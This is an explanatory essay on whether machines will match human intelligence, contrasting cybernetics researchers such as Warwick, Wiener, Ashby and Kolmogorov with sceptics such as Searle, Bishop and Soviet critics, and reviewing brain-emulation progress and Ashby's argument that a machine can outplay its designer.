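# Will machines match human intelligence? The case made by cybernetics researchers and the replies of sceptics in AI

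## What strong AI claims, and who the cybernetics researchers were

Strong AI, in one common sense of the phrase, is the claim that machines will one day be at least as intelligent as people. Some of its most confident defenders worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which began to form as a field in the 1940s. Many of the people who doubted the claim, or doubted a particular way of building such machines, worked in artificial intelligence (AI) itself.

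One version of the quarrel was between two colleagues at the University of Reading in England, Kevin Warwick and Mark Bishop. Warwick was professor of cybernetics there when he published *March of the Machines* in March 1997. According to Bishop's later summary, Warwick observed that robots with the brain power of an insect already existed, and predicted robots with the brain power of a cat soon and machines as intelligent as humans quickly after that. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an essay that Times Higher Education ran the day after the book came out, Warwick warned readers to be ready for "a life of slavery" once machines caught up, which he expected because of their advantages over brains. The interviewer in Archives of IT's *Professor Kevin Warwick final interview transcript* (2019) introduces him as an engineer known for connecting computer systems directly to the human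 nervous system, with the nickname Captain Cyborg.

Bishop had worked under Warwick at Reading. By his own account he disagreed with him in 1997 and still disagreed seventeen years later, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told a television interviewer that AI might redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and supersede us. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply for the magazine New Scientist, Bishop (2014) argued that computers will never replicate all human cognitive faculties. He named three obstacles. Computers lack understanding, because a program can handle symbols correctly without grasping what they mean, as the philosopher John Searle argued in his Chinese Room thought experiment. They lack consciousness, because if a robot's program gave it experiences, then everything would have to have experiences, even the cup of tea Bishop was drinking. And they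 lack mathematical insight, because, according to the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, mathematicians establish some truths by means that no mechanical procedure captures. Bishop still worried about autonomous weapons, because he thought they were stupid.

Warwick and Bishop disagree less directly than their tone suggests. Warwick allowed that machines "may never be conscious in the way humans are" and may never think exactly as we do, but he didn't believe this would stop them becoming far more intelligent. Bishop denied that machines will have *all* our faculties. So far both could be right, because a machine could lack one or two of those faculties and still beat every living person at chess, chemistry and tax law.

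They do contradict each other when Bishop goes further and argues for a "humanity gap" in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a book chapter that covers the same ground at more length. He thinks that some broad aspects of human mentality will always stay out of AI's reach, and that a person working alongside a future AI will remain more powerful than that AI on its own. This claim is about performance, so tests can provide evidence for or against it.

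### Two meanings of one phrase

Searle coined the phrase "strong AI" to ask a question about programs, not to make a forecast. A program is a list of computer instructions that spell out an algorithm, a procedure whose steps are so definite that anyone could follow them without judgement or ingenuity. Long division is an algorithm, and so is putting a list of names in alphabetical order.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "strong AI" for two claims. The first is that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", meaning that it literally understands things and has other mental states. The second is that its program therefore explains how people do the same. He contrasted this with "weak AI", which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, much as a meteorologist uses a model of a storm. He had no objection to weak AI.

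Strong AI in Searle's sense is best called the mind claim. It rests on computationalism, the view that the mind is a computation, so that running the right program is enough to have one. Searle's running example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered simple questions about stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Enthusiasts held that the program understood the story. That claim does not depend on how capable the program is, since it could be true of one far less capable than a person and false of one far more capable.

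Engineers and forecasters usually use "strong AI" in a different sense, to mean that machines will match or exceed people in intellectual performance. This is the capability claim, and such a machine is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects proposed definitions of AGI and related terms, including Searle's. Gubrud's 1997 definition requires systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Another defines human-level AI in terms of automating most of the tasks that people do for pay. A third sets the standard at the average human and keeps a separate label, AI+, for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A machine could meet one of these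 standards and fail the others, so the capability claim remains loose until somebody specifies which one is meant.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind today's neural networks, expects machine intelligence to keep developing unevenly, so he told National Geographic that the moment of crossing an AGI threshold might never come. This matters for both sides of the debate, because whether machines are "as intelligent as people" depends on many separate comparisons, which can come out differently.

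Writers often switch between the two senses. Bishop does so within a page of his chapter, where a footnote defines strong AI as the idea that machines will think, understand and be conscious in virtue of executing a program, while the main text moves from strong AI to machines that exceed human performance on all tasks. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) is closer to Searle, defining strong AI as the attempt to realise mental states in electronic computers and weak AI as the attempt merely to simulate them. Either usage is fine, but it is a mistake to treat evidence for one claim as if it settled the other, such as by citing a machine's exam results to show that it understands, or its lack of feelings to show that it will never run a company.

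### Four questions that come apart

It helps to pull the dispute into four questions, since a person can answer yes to some and no to others without any inconsistency:

- Is it possible for any machine, of whatever material, to match human intelligence?
- Would the right computer program be enough, or does the substrate matter too? (The substrate is the material in which a process runs, such as neurons or silicon.)
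- Will people in fact build such a machine, and if so when?
- Would the machine understand anything, or be conscious?

Suppose a machine does the whole of a scientist's job. It reads the literature, finds a gap, designs an experiment, runs it with a robot arm and writes up a result that other laboratories confirm. Suppose too that it understands nothing, just as a pocket calculator understands nothing about arithmetic. The capability claim would then hold, at least for science, even though the program had not given the machine a mind. A critic who objected that the machine doesn't really understand would be correct, but the machine could still replace the scientist.

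If the machine instead works only because its builders grew part of it from living nerve cells, and no program on a silicon chip can reproduce what that part does, then a machine can match a scientist but a program cannot. If the design is sound but nobody ever pays for it, or every government bans it, then the machine is possible but the forecast is still wrong.

Participants in the debate give mixed answers of this kind. Searle asked "Could a machine think?" and replied that *only* a machine could, meaning brains and whatever else has the same causal powers as brains. He denied that a program is sufficient by itself. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computationalism that sides with him, stresses that he never ruled out a conscious machine. Warwick was sure of the forecast and relaxed about consciousness. Bishop's three obstacles are all obstacles to *computation*, so even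 if all three are real, they leave open what a quite different sort of machine might do.

### Cybernetics, and how AI broke away from it

Cybernetics grew out of a wartime gunnery problem. According to Malapi-Nelson (2015) in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, an anti-aircraft shell in the Second World War could take up to 20 seconds to reach the right height. By then the aircraft had flown about two miles further, so a gunner had to aim at where it would be. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a machine that would predict this position statistically from the plane's earlier positions.

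That work led Wiener to feedback, the use of a system's results to correct what it does next. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures a few minutes later. In 1943 Wiener published a paper with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow on the role of feedback in controlling behaviour. The idea was attractive because one account could cover both a machine tracking a target and an animal chasing prey.

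A circle of mathematicians, engineers and brain scientists formed around Wiener. Social scientists joined through a series of meetings that the Macy Foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953 (Husbands, Holland and Wheeler, 2008, *The Mechanical Mind in History*). Wiener named the field, and his 1948 book, *Cybernetics, or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, did much to popularise it.

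John Bates, a London neurologist, founded a parallel group in Britain, the Ratio Club, and picked its other twenty members, mostly young neurophysiologists, engineers and mathematicians. The club held most of its meetings between September 1949 and July 1953. One member, W. Ross Ashby, had published on feedback in adaptive systems in 1940, three years before Wiener's paper. Husbands and colleagues rank him as the most important theorist of cybernetics after Wiener. Another member, W. Grey Walter, built the first autonomous mobile robots, with simple electronic circuits for a nervous system. Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, was also a member.

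In the early 1950s, the official Soviet press denounced cybernetics as a pseudoscience. By the end of the decade the state had accepted it, and the field's advocates there included Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians. Later, in the West, a branch called second-order cybernetics studied observers and living systems that maintain themselves.

The cyberneticists never shared one view of intelligent machines, so they made no single case for strong AI, and some would have rejected each other's arguments. Ashby broadened the idea of a machine to include learning and adaptation. John von Neumann, a mathematician in Wiener's circle who wrote the first description of the modern computer's basic design, tried to model the brain as a mechanism and, on Malapi-Nelson's reading, hit limits serious enough that he looked elsewhere. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins*,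 contrasts him with Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers. Berkeley considered any device a thinking machine if it handled information and flexibly controlled the order of its own operations, and he told readers how to build one from two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of homemade paper-tape readers. Von Neumann borrowed biological words freely (he called the computer's store its "memory") but would not call computers brains. In his last, unfinished lectures, he argued that nerve cells mix analogue and digital mechanisms, and so are not equivalent to switches.

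The field called AI dates from a proposal that John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and several colleagues wrote in August 1955 for a summer project the following year. Living Internet's *Dartmouth Artificial Intelligence (AI) Conference* reprints the proposal's founding conjecture that researchers could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it." The conjecture sets no date, and the word "simulate" leaves open whether such a machine would have a mind.

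McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that the organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 for the summer and got $7,500. He also recalled that almost everyone came for short visits that only partly overlapped, and that they did no real joint work. Only two parties brought results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their collaborator Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who later became one of the sceptics about strong AI, had one that learned to play checkers.

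In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by critics of AI, McCarthy wrote that he had wanted a new name for the field partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought cybernetics' concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wished neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. He also thought the key to AI was to program computers rather than build special machines, and he found that Wiener, von Neumann, Ashby and others had not thought in those terms. Turing, a member of the Ratio Club, had done so in a 1950 paper, so the two fields overlapped from the start. They still grew apart. For the next few decades "AI" mostly meant programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules, and Haigh quotes Newell's recollection that the people who preferred continuous, brain-like systems ended up in departments of electrical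 engineering.

Those brain-like systems included the artificial neural network, which came out of cybernetics. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, both members of Wiener's circle, described nerve cells as simple logic units wired together. A modern network has a great many such units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the products, and passes on a result that depends on the sum. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network produces an answer to an example, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This cycle, which Wiener would have recognised as feedback, repeats an enormous number of times.

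Symbolic programs dominated AI in the 1970s and most of the 1980s, and then neural networks came back. Haigh writes that "AI" now refers almost exclusively to neural networks trained on large data sets. The best known are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and are usually then trained further to carry out tasks. Given the opening of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

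A language model therefore draws on both sides of the split. Its design descends from the work of McCulloch and Pitts, but it runs as a program on a digital computer, as McCarthy wanted. A sufficiently patient person could in principle do all its calculations with pencil and paper, so Searle's 1980 argument, if it works at all, still applies even though the programs have changed. Bishop said the argument applied equally to an earlier network, which had learned to pick out cats in YouTube images.

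## The argument that the brain is a mechanism and can be matched by another

The simplest case for intelligent machines starts from the fact that one physical object already thinks. In steps, it goes like this:

- The brain is a physical system and obeys the same laws as everything else.
- What matters for thinking is how the brain processes information, and the material that does the processing makes no difference.
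- Some other system, which people could build, can process information in the same way.
- Therefore a machine can think.

The conclusion follows as long as "think" keeps the same meaning throughout. If "think" means doing intellectual work, the argument establishes that a machine could think, which the capability claim requires. If it also means understanding or being conscious, the argument depends much more on the premise about material.

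Few people on either side disputed that the brain is physical. The Soviet critics of thinking machines were materialists, and so, in his way, is Searle. A dualist, who believes the mind is something non-physical acting through the brain, would reject the argument at this point, but would then have to explain why a general anaesthetic stops the thinking.

### Logic from nerve cells

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts worked out what networks of their simple logic units can do. Until then, the premise that something else could process information as the brain does was little more than a hunch. Von Neumann gave the boldest reading of their result in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture to a conference in Pasadena in September 1948.

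In von Neumann's version, each unit has some inputs that excite it, some that inhibit it, and a threshold of 1 or 2. A unit fires if the number of active exciting inputs reaches its threshold and no inhibiting input is active. Its pulse comes out one time step later and can go to any number of units, including the one that sent it.

Take two signals, A and B, that both excite a unit with threshold 1. The unit fires when either signal is on, so it computes OR. With a threshold of 2 it fires only when both are on, so it computes AND. Exclusive-or, meaning one or the other but not both, is beyond any single unit of this kind. If A and B can each fire the unit alone, then the two together will fire it as well, and if B inhibits the unit, then B can never fire it. The way out is to add a further unit with threshold 1, which the OR unit excites and the AND unit inhibits:

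| A | B | OR unit (step 1) | AND unit (step 1) | Output unit (step 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This network can add two binary digits, A and B. The output unit gives the last digit of their sum and the AND unit gives the carry, since one plus one is 10 in binary. Larger networks of the same parts can add longer numbers. Units can also serve as memory. A unit with threshold 1 that feeds its output back to itself keeps firing once triggered, until another unit inhibits it, so it stores one yes-or-no fact.

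Von Neumann concluded from the general theorem that if a behaviour can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, some finite network of these units can carry it out. People had often claimed that the nervous system does things no mechanism could do, and some had named specific functions. Von Neumann thought the theorem refuted such claims, because if a critic could specify the function exactly, a network could perform it.

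His wording is slightly too broad. "Decide whether the brackets in a text match, however long the text" is a complete and unambiguous instruction, but no finite network can follow it for texts of every length, because it eventually runs out of units to keep count with. A person would also lose count, so this limit doesn't distinguish brains from networks.

Von Neumann knew that real nerve cells are messier than these units. The nerve impulse behaves roughly like a binary digit, since it either occurs or doesn't, but much of what goes on in a body depends on continuous quantities such as the chemistry of the blood. In the loop that keeps blood pressure steady, a nerve signals the pressure in separate pulses, muscles contract in response, and the blood reacts continuously, like any fluid. Even a single neuron is a continuous electrochemical device that acts as a switch under normal operating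 conditions. He pointed out that a vacuum tube is also a continuous device that acts as a switch, and nobody thought this stopped tubes from computing. He said that he treated the neuron as digital for simplicity.

Elsewhere in the lecture, von Neumann largely answered the question of how much the brain's continuous parts matter. Every continuous device has random fluctuations, or noise. The mechanical calculators of his day could keep noise down to about one part in 10,000 or 100,000, and electrical ones rarely did much better than one part in a hundred. A digital machine can gain another decimal place by adding another digit. It can therefore, in principle, follow a continuous process more finely than the noise in that process, and the brain couldn't have relied on the detail the machine leaves out.

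Von Neumann also saw that a network the theorem shows to be possible might be far too big to build. He estimated that the central nervous system has around 10¹⁰ neurons, while the two largest computers of 1948 had about 20,000 switches each. That gap in numbers has closed, since a single processor can now have more than 10¹¹ transistors, although a transistor does much less than a neuron.

Von Neumann worried more about the description. You can say how to recognise a triangle with straight sides, but the description gets longer and vaguer as you add triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their outlines, or made only of a patch of shading. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. Nobody knew whether a full account of that ability would fill thousands of volumes or millions, and von Neumann suspected that the simplest complete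 description might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. In that case the theorem would be true but no help, because you would have to copy the brain before you could write the specification.

Von Neumann was probably right that no short description exists, but engineers eventually found that they didn't need to write one. In a trained neural network, the weights, often billions of them, serve as a description that nobody wrote and nobody can read through and interpret.

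### Kolmogorov's "Automata and Life"

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defended the premise that material makes no difference in his lecture "Automata and Life", given at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961. He had meant it for the staff and postgraduates of his faculty, but it became a public event. Tondl (1963) reported in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* that the lecture met with great sympathy and also with very strong criticism. An English text appears in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968), a translation of a Moscow collection.

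Kolmogorov set out five theses in *Письмо А. И. Бергу* (1961), a letter to Aksel Berg, the admiral and engineer who headed the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics. He predicted that the theses would cause great disputes. The central one relies on a purely functional definition of thinking, under which any material system counts as thinking if one can sensibly discuss the problems of contemporary science or literature with it. If we accept this definition, he wrote, we must also accept that people could in principle create thinking beings artificially.

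Kolmogorov's reasons for this definition included space travel. Friedrich Engels had defined life as the form of existence of protein bodies, which was adequate while the only known life was on Earth, but space travellers might meet beings with a quite different structure. Kolmogorov asked his audience to consider an intelligent being in the shape of a mould spread over rocks. Checking it for neurons would not show whether it was thinking, so the definition has to be based on what the thing does.

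His other reason was that without an objective way to define words such as "will", "thought" and "emotion", we have no defence against solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. We judge from other people's behaviour that they have thoughts. He then imagined us being judged in the same way by an observer with no sympathy for human beings and no insight into them. The observer sees a crowd gather in a large hall in the evening. A few people climb on to a platform and make disorderly movements while the rest sit still, and then everyone goes home without discussing it. A good objective description would let this observer tell an evening at the theatre from a breakdown in the machinery.

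Kolmogorov also answered more technical doubts. He said that nervous systems combine discrete mechanisms with continuous ones, and strict regularity with chance, but he thought that the discrete mechanisms play the leading role and that nobody had shown them to be limited in principle. For example, a slalom skier's path is a smooth curve, but the brain's sense of that curve most likely depends on discrete mechanisms. A machine can use randomness too, although he warned that a fixed tape of random numbers stops being random if it is reused repeatedly. He dismissed the argument from the limits of formal systems because people can't answer every question either.

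Another objection was that the brain has too many cells for a machine to match. Kolmogorov replied by classifying numbers according to what one can do with them in practice. A number is small if you can run through every possible arrangement of that many elements, medium if you can only go through the elements one by one, and large if you can't even do that but can devise a system of labels that gives each element its own name.

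| | For a person | For a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Large | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ |

(The English edition prints the machine column badly, but these values fit his definitions. Labels of a hundred digits can distinguish 10¹⁰⁰ things, and labels of 10¹⁰ digits can distinguish 10 to the power of 10¹⁰.)

He illustrated the difference with switches. Three on-off switches have 2³ = 8 positions. A rule for whether a lamp is lit in each position can therefore take 2⁸ = 256 forms, few enough for a patient person to write out. Five switches have 32 positions and allow 2³² = 4,294,967,296 rules, too many for anyone to write out, so five is no longer a small number for us.

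Kolmogorov concluded that any problem that can only be solved by working through a large number of cases will stay out of reach however far technology advances. The interesting problems are the ones that can be solved by a shorter method. Chess, for example, has about 10¹²⁰ possible games by the usual estimate, and chess programs beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of them.

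Tondl gives about 10¹⁰ neurons for the cortex, which puts the brain in the classification's medium class for a machine, so a machine could list every cell but could never try every way of connecting them. Copying a particular brain is therefore a different task from finding a brain's design by blind search. Kolmogorov didn't think that a machine would need a part for every cell. He claimed that a skier on a slalom course takes in and processes more information in ten seconds than passes through a mathematician's head in forty seconds of hard thought. Conscious thinking handles rather little information, so a model of it might need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain. He gave no measurements for this, and it is the weakest step in the lecture, since the rest of the brain might be doing much of the processing behind the mathematician's few conscious thoughts.

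He was scathing about colleagues who oversold their machines. He described a music-composing program whose builders store the notes of about seventy songs. The machine takes four notes from one song, searches the others for places where the same four occur in the same order, picks one of these at random and copies the note that comes next. It then drops the first note and repeats the process with the new group of four. If it matches seven notes instead of four, it hardly ever finds a second song that fits, so it copies out the first song to the end. If it matches only two, it has so many choices that it produces cacophony. Yet authors had seriously claimed in print that using fewer notes would shift the machine towards contemporary jazz.

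Like the four-note machine, a language model picks each item based on the ones before it, but it learns how to do so in training, whereas the four-note machine looked up matches. Kolmogorov's mockery of the machines of 1961 was fair. He didn't use it to argue that prediction could never lead further, and that argument would have been wrong.

His deeper objection was that nobody could yet say, in objective terms, how a being that wants music differs from one that doesn't, so a composing machine modelled "purely external factors". This seems to conflict with his functional definition, which is based only on what a system does. They are consistent if the definition requires a wide range of behaviour, because producing tunes is one narrow function, while somebody who wants music also seeks it out, argues about it and gets bored with it.

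Kolmogorov's own example, though, strongly supports the claim that the machines of 2026 think, because people discuss science and literature with language models every day and often get a good deal out of it. Most people who deny that the models think will also deny that his definition captures thinking. Tondl had already raised this objection to Alan Turing's similar proposal to judge a machine by its conversation, arguing that a machine doesn't necessarily think just because somebody is convinced it does. The objection hardly affects the claim about what machines can do.

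### Does thinking need living matter?

Soviet writers had, in effect, been arguing over that definition before the lecture. In 1959 M. N. Andryushchenko argued in a philosophy journal that machines cannot think, because thinking is a product of highly organised living matter. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in attacked her article in the same journal the following year, and her answer was printed with the attack. The American translation of the exchange is titled *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (1961).

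Cybernetics researchers argued that life arose from lifeless matter through growing complexity of organisation, and that growing complexity might likewise produce something analogous to thinking in a machine. The fact that consciousness has appeared only in living things on Earth does not show that it can appear nowhere else.

Andryushchenko had also said that a machine has no aims, needs or criteria of its own. Her critics replied by describing a machine with artificial sense organs, a store of human knowledge in a formal language, and a general program. This program would write many candidate programs for the machine's conduct and pick the best by some criterion, such as preserving the machine's structure. Choosing a program would amount to setting a goal, and running it would amount to pursuing that goal.

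Andryushchenko's reply is better than its jargon suggests. A cybernetic toy that steers round an obstacle seems to be avoiding something unpleasant, but its builder could just as well have made it run into the obstacle for ever without harming it. An unplugged computer at an exhibition stays intact, and isolation is the best way to preserve it. But a living thing must constantly exchange matter with its surroundings or fall apart, so isolation kills it. She traced all needs, and eventually thought itself, to this precarious condition.

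She also gave the example of a bee building honeycomb. The bee solves the problem of getting the largest cell from the least material, which she said mathematicians solved only in the nineteenth century, yet nobody concludes that bees think. Quite different processes can produce the same result, so results alone can't show that a machine is thinking.

The bee is a good objection to inferring thought from one impressive performance, and chess programs have since provided another example. It has much less force against Kolmogorov's criterion, because a bee can build honeycombs but can't discuss a novel. The argument from metabolism explains where an animal's needs come from, but not why a system without such needs would fail at proving theorems or diagnosing diseases, and Andryushchenko didn't claim that it would. She accepted that the analogy between people and machines would deepen in terms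 of *results*, and even that a machine might come to have a quality analogous to consciousness, but she objected to calling any of it thinking. Her objections therefore don't refute the claim that machines could match human abilities, and both sides more or less knew this.

Her view was the more common one among Soviet specialists. The historian Kirtchik writes in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* that both enthusiasts and critics of cybernetics rejected the comparison of mind and machine, only partly for ideological reasons. They thought that computers could recombine old patterns but never create, and that human thinking is social, the work of countless generations and not only of the brain's chemistry. The editors of Kolmogorov's letter point out that Berg himself wrote in 1962 that machines do not think and never will.

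By 1968 the tone had softened. In the foreword to their collection, Berg and colleagues wrote that no cyberneticist or mathematician could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible, or say how to make one. They judged that most of the assertions the French physiologist Kossa had made in 1955, including that machines could not learn or move from the concrete to the abstract, already no longer held. But they insisted that intelligence means nothing outside society. They added that if science ever grew artificial organisms with some mental life, there would hardly be any reason to call them machines.

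Ernest Kol'man, one of the three editors, argued similarly in a separate answer to Kolmogorov. He wrote that if engineers one day build devices out of living cells, those devices will run on a living basis and differ fundamentally from computers. He added that people who stretch the word "machine" to cover human beings might as well say that dogs and chairs are the same because both have four legs. He was right that a definition can be too loose to be useful. But people would still have built a device grown from cells to a human design, so if it performed as well as a person, it would confirm the capability claim.

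Tondl reports a subtler criticism by two Soviet specialists, Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky. They granted that future automata would solve many intellectual problems, but not in the way people do, and they expected the difference to grow as the machines improved. Tondl found many precedents, such as jets, which imitate birds less closely than the first aeroplanes did, and automated bakeries, which no longer copy a baker's movements. This difference makes it harder to learn about the mind from successful machines, but if anything it favours the claim that machines can match human intelligence, since builders may not have to imitate the brain at all.

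### The argument as a plan to copy the brain

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more precisely in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argues that the human brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by emulation a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" could mean centuries, and a defeater is anything that stops people from using the capacity, such as a catastrophe, a ban or a loss of interest.

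This version defines success by behaviour, so it doesn't need the contested premise about material. A critic can agree with Andryushchenko or Searle that a simulated brain understands nothing and still accept the whole argument.

The premise that the brain is a machine could still hold if the brain relied on physical processes that no program can imitate, as Roger Penrose believes. A digital computer would then be the wrong sort of machine to match it, and builders would have to find another machine that used the same physics.

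The step from emulation to human-level intelligence looks nearly trivial given how Chalmers defines emulation, but there are two objections. One is that small errors will accumulate until the copy no longer behaves like the original. The copy will surely soon have different thoughts, but so would the original after an extra cup of coffee. Brains stay intelligent despite noise, drugs and the steady loss of cells, so an emulation doesn't have to be exact. The other is the Soviet objection that human thinking is a product of society. An emulation of a newborn's brain would need years of upbringing, but a copy of an educated adult's brain would include whatever society had put there.

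The remaining premise, that we will have the capacity, is a matter of engineering. The argument makes it hard to maintain that human-level machines are impossible, because anyone who says so has to deny that the brain is physical or point to something in it that no other device could ever reproduce. But the argument would hold just as well if the first emulation were two years away or eight hundred, so it can't be used to predict a date. It also isn't evidence for or against the methods that AI companies use today, because a language model isn't a copy of anybody's brain.

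### How far the copying has got

An emulation needs a map of the wiring, a model of what each cell does, and a computer powerful enough to run both. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that the map is not enough. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and nearly forty years later nobody had turned it into a simulation that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. The wiring shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals drifting through the animal change the way its cells respond.

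By the end of 2025, the largest complete brain that anyone had both mapped and simulated was the fruit fly's. Dorkenwald and colleagues published the map, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). In 2025, a separate team mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and counted roughly 166,000 neurons.

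Shiu and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), then simulated the fly brain using an earlier version of the map. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total over time, and fires when it crosses a threshold, much like the 1943 unit. When the team switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. These results from such a crude neuron support the view that much of what a brain does depends on its wiring. But the model reproduces only a few reflexes and is far from emulating a fly. It learns nothing, has no hormones or moods, and starts out silent, whereas a real brain is always active.

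In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a version of this model to a simulated fly body. The map stops at the neck, so the company had to get the machinery for moving the legs from another source.

Mammals are much further off. The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue that also records the cells' activity, from the MICrONS project in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. Late in 2025 a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with some 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The team evidently had enough computing power, but nobody has mapped the whole cortex of any mouse. They therefore filled in the wiring from general data about cell types and about which regions connect to which, and simulated a plausible mouse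 cortex rather than a copy of a real one. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

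## The argument that a machine can surpass its designer

Nobody would have to copy a brain if a machine could start out worse than its designer and then become better. The standard objection is that it can't, because a machine does only what it is told to do. It goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing answered her remark as an argument against thinking machines in general.

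A machine's behaviour follows from its designer's instructions, but that doesn't mean the designer already knows how to do whatever the machine does. Someone can write down the rules of long division without having worked out every quotient. Turing reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had predicted their behaviour too hastily. He also doubted that people are any more original, since a person's original work might have grown out of what a teacher taught them.

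A machine's ability to surprise its designer is weak evidence that it can surpass them. A calculator that produces an unexpected eighth decimal place has only done more arithmetic than its builder had the patience to do. Turing's more serious proposal was to build a machine like a child's mind and teach it, and he expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside. He compared changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement of them to natural selection. Two years later, Ashby worked out a similar idea for chess.

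### Ashby's chess player

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), Ashby gave the machine no advantage in search. If the designer can see three moves ahead, so can the machine, and it has to win by judging positions better. Ashby set this condition because a machine that examines millions of positions may beat its designer just by applying his own method faster, which would not show whether it can have better judgement than he has.

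A mediocre chess player designing a chess machine could write his own rules of good play into it, but those rules would forbid blunders and also some of the strongest moves, which look like blunders to him. A machine confined to his rules might never give up its queen for an attack that wins twelve moves later. Ashby proposed using a random source to generate ways of playing. Most will be bad, but some will be ones the designer would never have thought of or would have rejected. The machine then keeps those that win and drops those that lose. The designer only has to be able to tell who won, which a beginner can do.

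In an invented example, a game position has ten legal moves. The designer thinks three are sound and forbids the other seven. Against a given opponent, his three moves win 40, 45 and 50 per cent of the time. Six of the forbidden moves are worse than these, but the seventh wins 60 per cent of the time. A machine that follows his rules can't win more than 50 per cent of the time. A second machine picks among all ten moves at random until it has played each 1,000 times, then keeps the one with the most wins. It will almost certainly settle on the 60 per cent move, because the chance of the 50 per cent move winning at least as many games is only a few in a million.

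The second machine now plays this position better than its designer. It needed 10,000 games to reach this level, and it played most of them worse than he would have. If it had tried each move only ten times, the 50 per cent move would have won more games than the 60 per cent move about a quarter of the time.

Ashby presented the idea to the Macy conference in March 1952. Wiener's co-author Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, replied that randomness adds no information. They were right about the random source, since dice carry no information about chess, and the machine in the example could just as well have gone through the ten moves in alphabetical order. But the results of the 10,000 games show which moves are good, and the designer never had that information. The random source only makes sure that the machine tries things he would have left out.

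In the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a collection of Ashby's papers, the editor draws a similar conclusion from the chess paper. If a machine can use information from its own experience, its true designer is both the person who built it and the environment that sends it information. The editor connects this with the old argument that God must exist because the world shows so much design. That argument depends on the premise that nothing can show more design than its maker put in, and Ashby's chess player is meant as a counterexample.

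### Intelligence as selection

Ashby generalised the argument in a 1956 paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which the same chapter reprints. He set aside the question of what intelligence really is and started from the fact that we have problems and want answers. Answers as such, he wrote, are easy to produce. An equation thirteen symbols long, written in an alphabet of fifty signs, is one of 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. Ashby calculated that if you read each bounce of a molecule to the left or right as a binary digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child doodling could write it too, but could not keep from writing all the other strings. On this view, solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones, and a genius is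 remarkable for how well he rejects the rest.

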